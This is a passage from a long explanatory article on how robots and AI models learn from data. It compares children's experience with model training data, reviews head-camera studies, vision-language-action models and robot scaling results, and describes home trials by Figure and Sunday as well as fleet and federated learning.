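The smallest figure leaves out most of what a body does, including the skills that robots most need. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that the figure includes a cube solver's decision to turn a face, but not the grip, finger positions or small corrections by touch that carry out the turn. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from tripping would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

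Zheng and Meister reply that people learn little unconsciously. They cite kittens raised seeing only vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to a 40-degree range of edge directions instead of the usual 180, and calculate that this adaptation amounts to two bits of learning. The calculation may be right for edge directions, but it is a strange way to measure what a child knows about cups, water and stairs.

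A more basic problem is that how much a learner keeps is different from how much it has to see to learn it. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers, which would take up about 3 terabytes at two bytes each. It therefore keeps a small fraction of its 133 terabytes of training text, but that doesn't mean 3 terabytes of text would have been enough to train it. Zheng and Meister's figure is a limit on what a child can report or act on, while LeCun's argument is about what the child learns from.

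Counted in words, however, children get far less data than language models. *AI Learning Efficiency* allows a child 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a deliberately exaggerated rate, and still reaches only 105 million words by age four. DeepSeek's tokens come to about 24 trillion words, over 200,000 times as many. Children still learn to talk, so either the rest of their experience makes up for the missing words or they are much better learners than the models. Vision can't be the whole explanation, because children who are blind from birth learn to talk too.

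### Training on a child's recordings

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of head-camera recordings from one child. The recordings came from SAYCam, a dataset of weekly recordings from three children aged 6 to 32 months. They trained the network to give similar numerical codes to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to mismatched frames and words. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

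*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) repeated the experiment with all three children, using automatic transcription to get about seven times as much data. The networks again learned to connect words with things, so learning some words this way is clearly possible. But Vong's main test covered only 22 common words, and its pictures came from the same child's recordings, so the network may have learned only what a ball looks like in those recordings.

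A harder test has since given poor results. BabyView is a newer collection of more than 860 hours of sharper head-camera video from about thirty children. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on it. One learned to match pictures with words, as Vong's did, and the other learned to produce the words that went with a picture. They also trained both kinds on comparable amounts of adults' first-person video, instructional videos and photographs with written captions. Their test has about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and grammar, using words from each model's own training data, and guessing scores 50%.

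| Training data | Matching model | Word-producing model |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras (BabyView) | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' first-person video | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Captioned photographs, three quarters of captions shuffled | 61.2% | 50.9% |

Existing models trained on large amounts of web data scored between 79% and 93%. Lin and colleagues blame the loose connection between what a child hears and sees. A caption describes its photograph, whereas a parent may say "we'll see Grandma later" while the child looks at a sock. On their 0-to-1 measure of how well words match pictures, the captioned photographs score 0.92 and BabyView scores 0.01.

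The shuffling experiment supports this explanation, since scores fell as more captions were mismatched and reached chance when every caption was wrong. But the matching model still scored 61% with three quarters of the captions shuffled, so it can tolerate a lot of mismatch. Either the speech and video in a child's recordings match far less than a quarter of the time, or something else is wrong with the data. Transcription errors could be the problem. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) analysed 325 hours of BabyView speech using software with a word error rate of about 35%. A model trained on such a transcript gets a much less accurate version of the conversation than the child heard.

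Some researchers remove poorly matched video and speech before training. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), which uses 478 hours from SAYCam, keeps only the pairs that another trained model scores as similar enough. This is a sensible way to get a better model, but a child has to work out for itself which remarks are about what it sees.

Models do much better at visual tasks than at learning words. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on 868 hours of BabyView video without the speech. The network gets one full frame and a tenth of another, taken less than half a second later, and is trained to predict the rest of the later frame. The full frame shows what things look like, so the network can use the fragments to work out how they moved.

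Aw and colleagues tested what the network had learned by altering its input slightly and checking how its prediction changed. For instance, they shifted a small patch of a cup and looked at which other parts of the picture the network predicted would move with it. Those parts together make up the object the network has picked out, in this case the cup. It learned to do this without anyone labelling objects during training.

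The network was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It tracked motion nearly as well as specialised systems trained with human labels, and matched several of them at outlining objects. It also scored nearly 100% on most of the short physics problems it was tested on, such as what happens to a block when a hand pulls away the one beneath it. A second version, trained on 132 hours of recordings from a single child, did about as well on most tasks, even when it was trained on them only once and in roughly chronological order.

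These are impressive results from so little video, although the physics test is easy. A prediction passes if it is closer to the real outcome than the unchanged first frame. The test covers a fraction of a second and doesn't check whether the network remembers an object once it is out of sight. The results also depend heavily on the method. V-JEPA2, a video model of the kind LeCun favours, did nearly as well on the physics problems when trained on its usual data, but not when trained on BabyView.

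These models are hard to compare with a child of the same age. Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley found in 2012 that infants of six to nine months already look at a named food or body part more often than chance would predict. Most two-year-olds say a few hundred words. A score of 53.6% looks poor beside that, but BabyView holds only about three months of waking life, and a three-month-old hardly knows any words either. A two-year-old has had roughly ten times as much experience.

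For vision, comparing children and models on the same amount of experience favours the model. Infants usually begin to see depth with both eyes at around four months, and Aw and colleagues' network could do so with less than four months' worth of video. They caution that nobody has yet built properly matched tests of these abilities for children and models.

### What a recording leaves out

None of these models chose what to look at. Held and Hein tried to isolate the effect of that choice with their kitten carousel. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held*, the kittens spent eight weeks in the dark except for three hours a day on the carousel. Held and Hein then put them on a "visual cliff", a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens told the two sides apart, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so.

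This result has at least two other possible explanations. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out that the passengers may have seen the drop but not learned to connect what they saw with moving their legs. They may also have been bored. When Richard Walk and colleagues repeated the study in 1988, they added passengers with more reason to pay attention, including some that could control their cart's motion. They concluded that attention could replace self-produced movement.

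A machine version of the carousel is easier to interpret because software doesn't get bored. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney trained pairs of networks on Atari video games. One network played, while the other learned from the same play in the same order. The passive network usually ended up much worse at the game. It overrated moves that the active network seldom made, and it couldn't correct the mistake by trying them itself. Letting it learn partly from its own play closed much of the gap.

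This is strong evidence that learning to act requires testing one's own guesses, but weaker evidence that learning to see does. The passive network eventually had to choose moves, whereas Aw and colleagues' network only had to predict what a camera would show, and every new frame provided a check on its prediction.

A model trained on a recording can't choose what to look at or handle, but it still gets some of the benefit of the child's choices. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) trained models on what 38 toddlers looked at while they played with 24 objects. The models learned to recognise the objects better from the toddlers' real gaze than from random eye movements or none, and one toddler's gaze was almost as useful as that of all 38. *Active Object Manipulation Facilitates Visual Object Learning* (2019) found that toddlers provide better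 training pictures when they hold an object themselves than when they only look at it.

A toddler chooses views that suit the gaps in their own knowledge. A model trained on recordings of those views has different gaps and can't choose views to fill them. In *Active Perception and Representation for Robotic Manipulation*, Zaky, Paruthi and colleagues (2020) let a simulated robot arm move its own camera before grasping. It did 8% better than a version with a fixed camera. Part of this modest gain may come simply from having more than one view.

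The recordings don't capture touch or effort. Aw and colleagues left weight out of their physics test because a hand pushes a heavy object and a light one along the same path. The child holding the object feels the difference, but the video may not show it. More hours of footage would do little to fix this. The same problem affects the first-person video of adults that companies now use to train robots.

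### What evolution supplies

Children are also born with structure that no recording of childhood contains. Jiang stresses that natural selection never shaped a nervous system without a body. A newborn's brain already suits its body's muscles, joints and signal delays. If so, 16,000 hours is the wrong figure to compare with a language model's training, because it leaves out what evolution contributed to the child's ability to learn.

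A child can inherit only so much knowledge this way. Zheng and Meister calculate that the human genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, while a full description of the brain's connections would take about 50 terabytes, so genes can't specify the connections one by one. They can supply rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly, as in the retina, where millions of nerve cells belong to only about 100 types. But the genome's size is a poor measure of how valuable those rules are, because a short rule can take a very long search to find.

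Psychologists disagree about what the rules contain. Some, including Elizabeth Spelke, argue that infants are born expecting, for instance, that objects hold together and still exist when hidden. Others think a general way of learning is enough. Aw and colleagues' results favour a middle position. Their network started with no knowledge of objects, but its design determined how it learned. When they hid 45% of both frames instead of most of the second one, the network learned much less from the same children's video. That change to the design can be described very briefly, so a genome could easily hold something like it.

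Aw and colleagues also wrote the procedures that extract depth and objects from the network, such as shifting a patch and seeing what moves with it. Their suggestion that evolution may have built comparable circuits into the brain is speculation. Their experiment shows only that a machine with this much built-in structure can learn some of what infants learn.

If evolution gave children built-in structure for learning, a child's recordings may contain enough for a child to learn from but not enough for a machine. Engineers trying to build general intelligence would have to supply the missing structure by designing better learning rules or by first training the model on much more data. Lin and colleagues have set up a public challenge to test how far better rules can go, in which models may train only on BabyView. The challenge is a good way to study how children learn, but a company that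 wants a capable machine can start with a model already trained on text and use the recordings to teach it what text leaves out.

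## How robots are trained to act, and how well they cope in new places

A model trained on text and images can name the objects in a kitchen but can't lift a mug, because its training doesn't connect images with motor commands. Robot developers usually supply that connection by building a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

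### From a camera image to a movement

Lin, Arora and colleagues describe a typical example from the Toyota Research Institute in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*. It takes images from several cameras and an instruction, such as to put a brush in a bowl. A vision-language model, already trained on pictures and text, reduces these to a list of numbers that summarises the scene and the task. A second network, the action head, turns the list into movements.

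Some robots give their policies more information. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, by the American company Figure, the policy for its humanoid robot also uses palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and readings of the body's own position. The policy controls everything from the legs to individual fingers.

The action head produces movements in short sequences called chunks, each sixteen movements long in Toyota's model. The robot carries out some or all of a chunk before it gets a new one. Planning several movements at once makes the motion smoother and leaves fewer decisions to get wrong, but the robot reacts more slowly if a mug slips in the middle of a chunk.

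People do the same task in different ways, which makes their movements hard to imitate. If half the demonstrators reach around a bottle to the left and half to the right, a network that learns the average will send the gripper straight into the bottle. Toyota's model avoids this with flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into one plausible movement. Training works as follows:

1. Take a recorded chunk of movements, A, and a chunk of random numbers of the same size, ε.
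2. Pick a number τ between 0 and 1 and mix the two: noisy chunk = τA + (1 − τ)ε. At τ = 0 this is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recording.
3. Give the network the images, the instruction, the noisy chunk and τ, and have it predict the direction from the noise to the recording, which is A − ε.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error, ‖predicted direction − (A − ε)‖².

Suppose the recorded movement is 4 centimetres to the right and the random number is −2. The direction is 4 − (−2) = 6. Halfway along, at τ = 0.5, the noisy movement is 1 centimetre, and adding half of 6 gives the recorded 4. On a real job the robot has no recording to aim for, so its software starts with random numbers and moves them a little at a time in the direction the network predicts. Different random starts may end in a reach to the left or to the right, but few should end in the middle.

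Training usually has two stages. Pretraining gives the model experience of many tasks, and fine-tuning then adapts it to one job or one robot with far fewer examples. Toyota's recordings of its own robots cover 403 tasks in 523 hours, and its researchers used 200 demonstrations to fine-tune the model for each new long task. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a fine-tuning service in which customers upload recordings from their own robots. There would be little demand for this service if a pretrained model could do any job without further training.

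### Where the recordings come from

Language models could learn from the internet, but Potter points out in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) that there is no comparable stock of public robot data. Companies therefore have to make their own. The four main methods differ in cost and in how closely the data matches what the robot will have to do.

Teleoperation produces the training data that most closely matches the robot. A person drives the robot through a task while the system records camera images and the position of every joint, so the data contains only movements that this robot can make. This is expensive because every hour of data requires a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel what the robot is holding, which makes delicate work clumsy, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

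Wearable devices let people record training data without a robot. According to the Chinese news report *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (IT之家, 2026), volunteers for Sunday Robotics, a Californian company, do housework in a sensor glove that costs about $200 to make and closely matches the hand of the company's robot. The wearer can feel the object and work at normal speed. The recordings don't capture how the robot's arms and motors behave, so the developer has to add some robot data later.

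First-person video takes even less equipment and can come from almost any home. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that the company's robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from this kind of video alone. Handling objects requires more precision, and *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) explains that exact three-dimensional finger movements are extremely difficult to recover from a flat picture. An hour of video is cheap, but the quantities companies now want are expensive. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure decided to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores.

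A robot's own attempts produce training data that fits its body exactly and includes the failures that demonstrators avoid. But the robot needs some skill before its attempts are useful, and each attempt takes time on a real machine. Companies therefore tend to have robots learn by imitation before they practise on their own. Sunday's robots first learn from the glove recordings and then practise on the company's test rigs, where they correct their own mistakes.

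### Evidence that more data helps

The American company Generalist has published the longest series of results on how performance changes with the amount of data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained versions on different amounts of this data, fine-tuned them on the same 16 sets of tasks and measured how far their predicted movements were from recorded ones. The error fell along a power law:

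L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth. Models with a billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

A smaller prediction error does not guarantee a better robot, since an error of a millimetre matters much more when inserting a key than when moving above an empty table. But Generalist found that more pretraining also raised success rates on real robots, in comparisons where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching, and that the quality and variety of data mattered more than the number of hours.

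By April 2026 the company had half a million hours, more than the waking hours of an 80-year life. Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026) reports that the pretraining data came from wearable devices and contained no robot data at all. About an hour of robot data per task was then enough for these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
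| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first column shows that movements recorded from people can help a robot a great deal. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because Generalist also changed the training methods and let the robots learn from their own attempts. The company chose the tasks and ran the tests, and it says other tasks did not reach 99%. Each test also repeated one job, which is easier than doing that job in an unfamiliar house.

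Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) tests how quickly a model can learn a new task. The researchers put a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds into the model's 30-second memory. Without further training, the robot then succeeded in an average of 59% of its attempts across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Ten training steps on five minutes of recordings (about 50 demonstrations) raised the average to 83%.

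The fine-tuned models sometimes used methods nobody had shown them. One model that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush also swept with a banana. When it had a dustpan, it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. Generalist found no examples of a dustpan used this way in its training data.

This is real progress on learning from little data, although the tasks are simple and the model had already trained for more than eight months. The ten training steps changed its weights by less than 0.15%, and Generalist itself compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. The 59% version does not help with continual learning either, because the robot presumably loses the skill once the demonstration drops out of its 30-second memory.

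Companies rarely change one thing at a time, so a study by Lin, Arora and colleagues is a useful check. They trained 89 policies on different mixtures of data and tested them in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 trials on real robots. The baseline policy learned only from data collected on the robot it would control. Adding general pictures and text made policies better at new tasks, following instructions and coping with changes in lighting and background. Adding data from other kinds of robot also helped. Neither addition made a significant difference to tasks the robot had already practised.

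Training on videos of people made robots better at new tasks when a language model described the movements in words. Converting the movements into a numerical code with another network also helped, but the gain disappeared once the robot had plenty of its own data. Lin, Arora and colleagues conclude that progress towards general robots depends on progress in models that understand pictures and language.

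That conclusion favours starting from a language model over learning everything from physical experience, but the choice of tests may have influenced it. Some of the new tasks involved telling fruit from vegetables or finding "red food", where knowledge from pictures and text helps. The researchers also had only 2,271 hours of human video and did not try to extract detailed finger movements from it. Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on over two hundred times as many hours of data, from devices designed to capture hand movements.

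### Why long jobs fail

A robot that is reliable at each step of a job can still often fail to finish it. If a job has twenty steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 82% of its attempts (0.99²⁰). To complete 99% of them, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time. Twenty steps is not many for housework, since Toyota's long tasks, which include packing a bag and putting away clean dishes, average 13 steps in a minute and a half.

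The calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. But one mistake often does lead to another when a policy has learned by imitation, because demonstrations rarely show how to recover.

Suppose the robot notices each failed step and can try once more with the same chance of success. Its chance of failing a step drops from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, and it completes 99.8% of the jobs. Learning to try again can therefore help more than learning to be slightly more precise, as long as the mistake is reversible, like dropping a towel rather than breaking a glass.

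### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure published the results of a test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes around San Francisco. The humanoid robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and it completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure rented the homes, ran the trials and scored them. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the results, describes the test's rules in detail.

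A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job without a person stepping in for safety. Trials also had time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. To see what pretraining contributed, Figure compared Helix 2.5 with an otherwise identical model trained only on the recordings for each task.

| Job | What the robot had to do | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
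|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 5% | 40% |
| Towels | Fold all four and put them in a basket | 9% | 62% |
| Bed | Place two pillows and both top corners of the duvet, and spread it flat | 11% | 67% |
| All trials | | 8% | 56% |

Much of the difference between jobs may come from their length. If the robot's chance of success was the same for every item within a job, a 40% success rate at tidying about 14 toys means roughly 94% per toy, while 62% at folding four towels means 89% per towel. The robot may have been better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel, even though it failed at the whole tidying job more often.

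Figure calls these results "zero-shot", meaning that it had neither trained the robot nor recorded anything in the test homes. It also checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for the three jobs. But it had taught the robot those jobs elsewhere, and it used a separately fine-tuned version of the model for each. The test therefore shows that a skill can transfer to a new house, but not that the robot could work out an unfamiliar chore.

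The pretraining data came from Index, Figure's collection of human activity. More than 90,000 people contribute to it each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). At that rate, Index gains about 350,000 hours a week, more than all of GEN-0's training data. No job in the test made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026). But 1.9% of a single week's recordings at the later rate would be over 6,000 hours, so the model may have seen a great deal of folding.

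The rise from 8% to 56% is good evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot to cope with new places. It doesn't show that recordings work better than text and images, because the comparison model started from random weights, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model. Testing a third version that also started from a vision-language model in the same 30 homes would have compared the two approaches directly.

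Figure also trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and found that prediction error fell each time. It used the first three results to forecast the fourth almost exactly. 极客公园, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that two robot builders were unimpressed. Tony Zhao, the head of Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot still failed almost half the time and said that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoids, said the numbers proved that imitation learning does not generalise at all.

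Zhao's objection is fair, especially for homes with children and breakable things. Ensslen's goes too far, because he counts a robot as generalising only if it works in a new place every time. By that standard, a person who sometimes struggles with an unfamiliar washing machine would fail too. The policy made two thirds of the beds in houses that were new to it, so it must have learned something transferable. It is still unknown whether more data will raise the 56% to 95%, because Figure's forecast was about prediction error, not finished chores.

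### Newer results from other laboratories

The ACT-2 model from Zhao's company, Sunday, folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in a test, but 极客公园 cautions against comparing this directly with Figure's 62%. Each of Sunday's trials involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. At 99.1% per garment, a robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, so the longer job explains only a small part of the gap. Sunday's robot also moves on wheels, so it doesn't have to balance.

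On 4 December 2026, the robotics company Sunday published results from customers' homes. 周 (2026) reports in the Chinese news story *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that, over several weeks, the robots did 121 folding jobs involving 1,860 garments in 20 homes they had not trained in. They ran without remote control for 99.8% of the working time and had no hardware failures. The customers came from the company's waiting list, so these tests were probably less like demonstrations than tests in homes rented by a company would be.

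The 0.2% figure is a share of time, not a success rate. If every job had taken an hour, it would come to about 15 minutes in total, enough for five interventions of three minutes each. That would be very good, but it doesn't measure how well the clothes were folded. Folding is also the only task in the results. Sunday has strong evidence of reliability at one chore and Figure has weaker reliability at three, but neither has shown a robot that can do whatever chores a house needs.

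Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) makes the broader claim that the company's Dream-1 model can control robots it was not trained on, in tasks nobody has demonstrated to it, as long as the robots have two arms and simple grippers. If this works reliably, a new robot could do useful work without recordings from its own body.

Other researchers have tried programming robots instead of training them by imitation. In a November preprint, the ACE-CaP Team used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to develop programs for a two-armed robot, which then ran them without the model. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026). A language model can evidently produce some physical skill without copying anyone's movements, although repeating eight tasks with a fixed robot is much easier than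 working in a stranger's bedroom.

Scores on the simulated RoboDojo tasks also suggest that a general-purpose model is well ahead of models built for robots, though the scores may not be comparable. On 1 December, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that a specialised robot model from Manifold AI led the main ranking with a success rate of 36%. Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, is 64.9%.

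### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that collecting more recordings will produce general-purpose robots soon. His 2025 article makes the case with a simple comparison:

1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that train a large vision-language model.
2. A robot needs video paired with motor commands, which the internet doesn't contain.
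3. The largest such dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year.
4. At that rate, a robot dataset as large as a language model's would take 100,000 years to collect.

Goldberg expects large models trained on data to win eventually, but he disagrees about when. In the meantime, he would combine learning with older engineering methods, such as calculating explicitly how an arm should move, to make robots reliable enough to sell. Those robots could then collect data while they worked. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells package-sorting robots built this way, so he has a commercial interest in his argument, as Generalist and Figure do in theirs.

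Three months later, GEN-0's announcement carried the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". GEN-0's 270,000 hours of data equal 31 years, and GEN-1's half a million hours equal 57. Index now gains about 40 years of recordings every week. The gap Goldberg described has shrunk considerably in a little over a year, but 57 years is still less than a thousandth of 100,000 years. Most of the new data also doesn't meet his second condition, because it records people and contains no motor commands.

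GEN-1 is the best evidence against that condition. If an hour of robot data is enough to adapt a model that has only learned from people, not all the recordings need to contain motor commands. So far, the evidence covers only short, repetitive tasks. Goldberg's comparison also assumes that a robot needs as many years of experience as a language model needs of reading, and nobody knows whether it does. An hour of folding towels contains fewer new ideas than an hour of reading, but a household robot doesn't need to know many of the subjects a language model reads about, such as medieval history.

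Some predictions about home robots have also been too cautious. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of challenges for humanoid robots, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. He thought home robots were 15 years away. Robots beat his test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The pace surprised Holson, although completing a challenge is easier than doing the same task every day in any house.

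### Whether dexterity needs touch

Rodney Brooks, whose office robots worked without a central model of the world, objects to both the kind and the amount of data used to train robots. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that video leaves out touch, the sense that skilled hands depend on most. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. When researchers numbed a volunteer's fingertips, lighting a match took several times as long, even though the volunteer could still see. Speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers already knew how to record sound and pictures, and Brooks points out that nobody has a comparable way to record touch.

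Recordings of human movements can include responses to touch, because a person wearing a glove or holding a gripper feels the object and adjusts their grip. But a policy can copy a response at the right moment only if the robot's sensors detect what prompted it. If the object starts to slip and the cameras don't detect it, the policy won't adjust the grip.

Figure seems to accept part of Brooks's argument, since it has put touch sensors in its robot's fingertips that can detect a force as small as three grams, according to Fox. The chores in the 30-home test hardly needed such sensitivity, because a clumsy grip wouldn't damage toys, towels or pillows. But GEN-1's phone packing and GEN-1.5's handling of zips suggest that robots can do some fairly delicate work without anything like a human sense of touch. Researchers could test Brooks's claim directly by training the same policy with and without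 touch sensors and comparing how well each version lights a match.

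## How a fleet of robots pools experience into one model

A robot that learns from its own attempts can practise only as fast as it can work. Packing a phone into its box takes a robot two or three minutes, so a robot working nonstop would manage only a few hundred attempts a day. Fleet learning gets round this limit by having many robots practise at once, training one shared policy on everything they do, and sending that policy back to all of them.

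### Google's grasping robots

Some of the first large fleets, run by Google, learned to pick objects out of a bin. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 grasping attempts. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) then used seven robot arms and a different learning method.

A robot earned a reward of 1 if it was holding something above a certain height at the end of an attempt, and software confirmed this from camera images after the robot had dropped the object back. Because nobody had to judge the attempts, the arms could run unattended at night and at weekends. They made 580,000 attempts over four months.

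From these attempts a network learned to score possible movements. Training moved each score towards this target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (best score in the next situation)

Here s is the situation, a is a movement, r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes quicker success score higher. Most movements bring no immediate reward, but over many updates the credit for a successful lift spreads backwards to closing the gripper, and then to the approach. To choose a movement, the software scored 64 random candidates, then scored 64 more that resembled the best six, and chose the one with the highest score.

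The robots picked up 96% of objects they had not trained on, compared with 78% for the earlier system. They also developed their own techniques, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grasp.

Training on the stored attempts alone gave only 87%. The rest of the improvement came from 28,000 attempts by the newest version of the policy, which added less than 5% to the data. Kalashnikov and colleagues think the new attempts corrected the network's overrating of some movements, a problem the passive Atari players also had.

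*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that early fleets concentrated on grasping because a robot can check for itself whether it is holding something. It is much harder to check automatically whether a shirt is neatly folded, so newer fleets still depend on people to judge or correct the robots.

### Once round the loop

AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, helped to develop three fleet-learning systems published in 2026. The simplest appears in work by Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SOP*. Their ten two-armed robots restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes, all with the same policy. The loop works like this:

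1. A central server sends the current policy to every robot.
2. Each robot works on its task and records its camera images, joint positions and movements. A person can take over when it is about to fail.
3. When the attempt ends, the robot uploads the whole recording, including any corrections.
4. The server adjusts the policy's weights, using a mixture of new recordings and older demonstrations.
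5. The server sends out the new weights, and each robot loads them before its next attempt.

The robots never change policy in the middle of an attempt, so each recording shows the behaviour of a single version of the policy. They also don't wait for each other, so while one robot is folding a shirt, the server may be training on a recording of another handling a box.

The mixture in step 4 protects old skills. Every task gets an equal share of the training, however many recordings it has produced. Within a task, new recordings make up 20% to 80% of the training data, and their share rises when the policy predicts them badly.

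After three hours, success rates were between 94% and 98% on the three kinds of task. Pan and colleagues also compared this practice with more demonstrations, using a policy that had received only half the usual pretraining. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Corrections during the policy's own attempts address the mistakes it actually makes, which demonstrators can't anticipate.

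### Pooling recordings or averaging weights

In all the fleets described here, the robots send their recordings to one place, where a central learner trains one network on the whole collection. Federated learning is a different arrangement in which the recordings stay where they are. Each site trains its own copy of the policy and sends back only the changed weights, which the server averages:

θ = Σ (nₖ / n) θₖ

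Here θₖ is the set of weights from site k, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total. A site with 300 examples therefore counts three times as much as a site with 100. The server sends the average back to every site and the process repeats.

*AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (2026) gives privacy, limited bandwidth and boundaries between organisations as reasons to work this way. A family might be happy for its robot to learn in the kitchen but not for video of the kitchen to leave the house.

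The average of two good policies may not be a good policy. If training at one site raises a weight and training at another lowers it, averaging can cancel what both have learned. Pal, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *FedDRMan*, warn that simple averaging can be destructive when sites have different tasks and surroundings. Their method uses the shared policy as a teacher during each site's training to keep the local copies from drifting too far apart. It reached 80.7% in simulation, 11.6 points better than the best alternative they tested.

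Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*. They divided 40 simulated tasks among eight sites and trained three existing policies both ways.

| Policy | Parameters | Pooled recordings | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3.2 billion | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | 96.8% | 91.0% |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 90.0% | 75.3% |

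Averaging did not make the best policy perform worse, perhaps because it was pretrained well enough that each site had to change it only a little. But the simulated sites all used identical robots. When Duan and colleagues repeated the comparison with real arms at two and three sites, pooling still performed better than averaging. They attribute this to calibration, since the same command moves two real arms to slightly different positions.

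Federated learning is still unproven on a working fleet. *FLAME* (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025) described the use of federated learning for robots that handle objects as largely unexplored, and the real arms in the 2026 comparison only stacked coloured cubes. The method may matter more once robots work in thousands of private homes, where the owners of the recordings have a reason not to share them.

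### Learning from failures as well as successes

A robot trained by imitation learns little from failed attempts, because copying them would teach it to fail. But a robot that brews tea correctly and then knocks over a cup has done most of the job well. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to learn from both successful and failed attempts.

One policy was trained for eight tasks on 16 of AgiBot's two-armed robots. Four were kinds of grocery restocking. The other four, which usually take three to five minutes each, were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

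Training starts with value learning. As in QT-Opt, a network called the critic scores movements by the success they are likely to lead to, with a reward of 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. QT-Opt assumed that the robot would continue with the highest-scoring movement the software could find, even one that no robot had tried. Wang and colleagues consider only the kinds of movement in the recordings. A second network learns how widely the critic's scores for those movements vary in each situation, and the critic's target uses a point fairly high in that range:

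target = r + γᴴ × (the τ-quantile of scores in the next situation)

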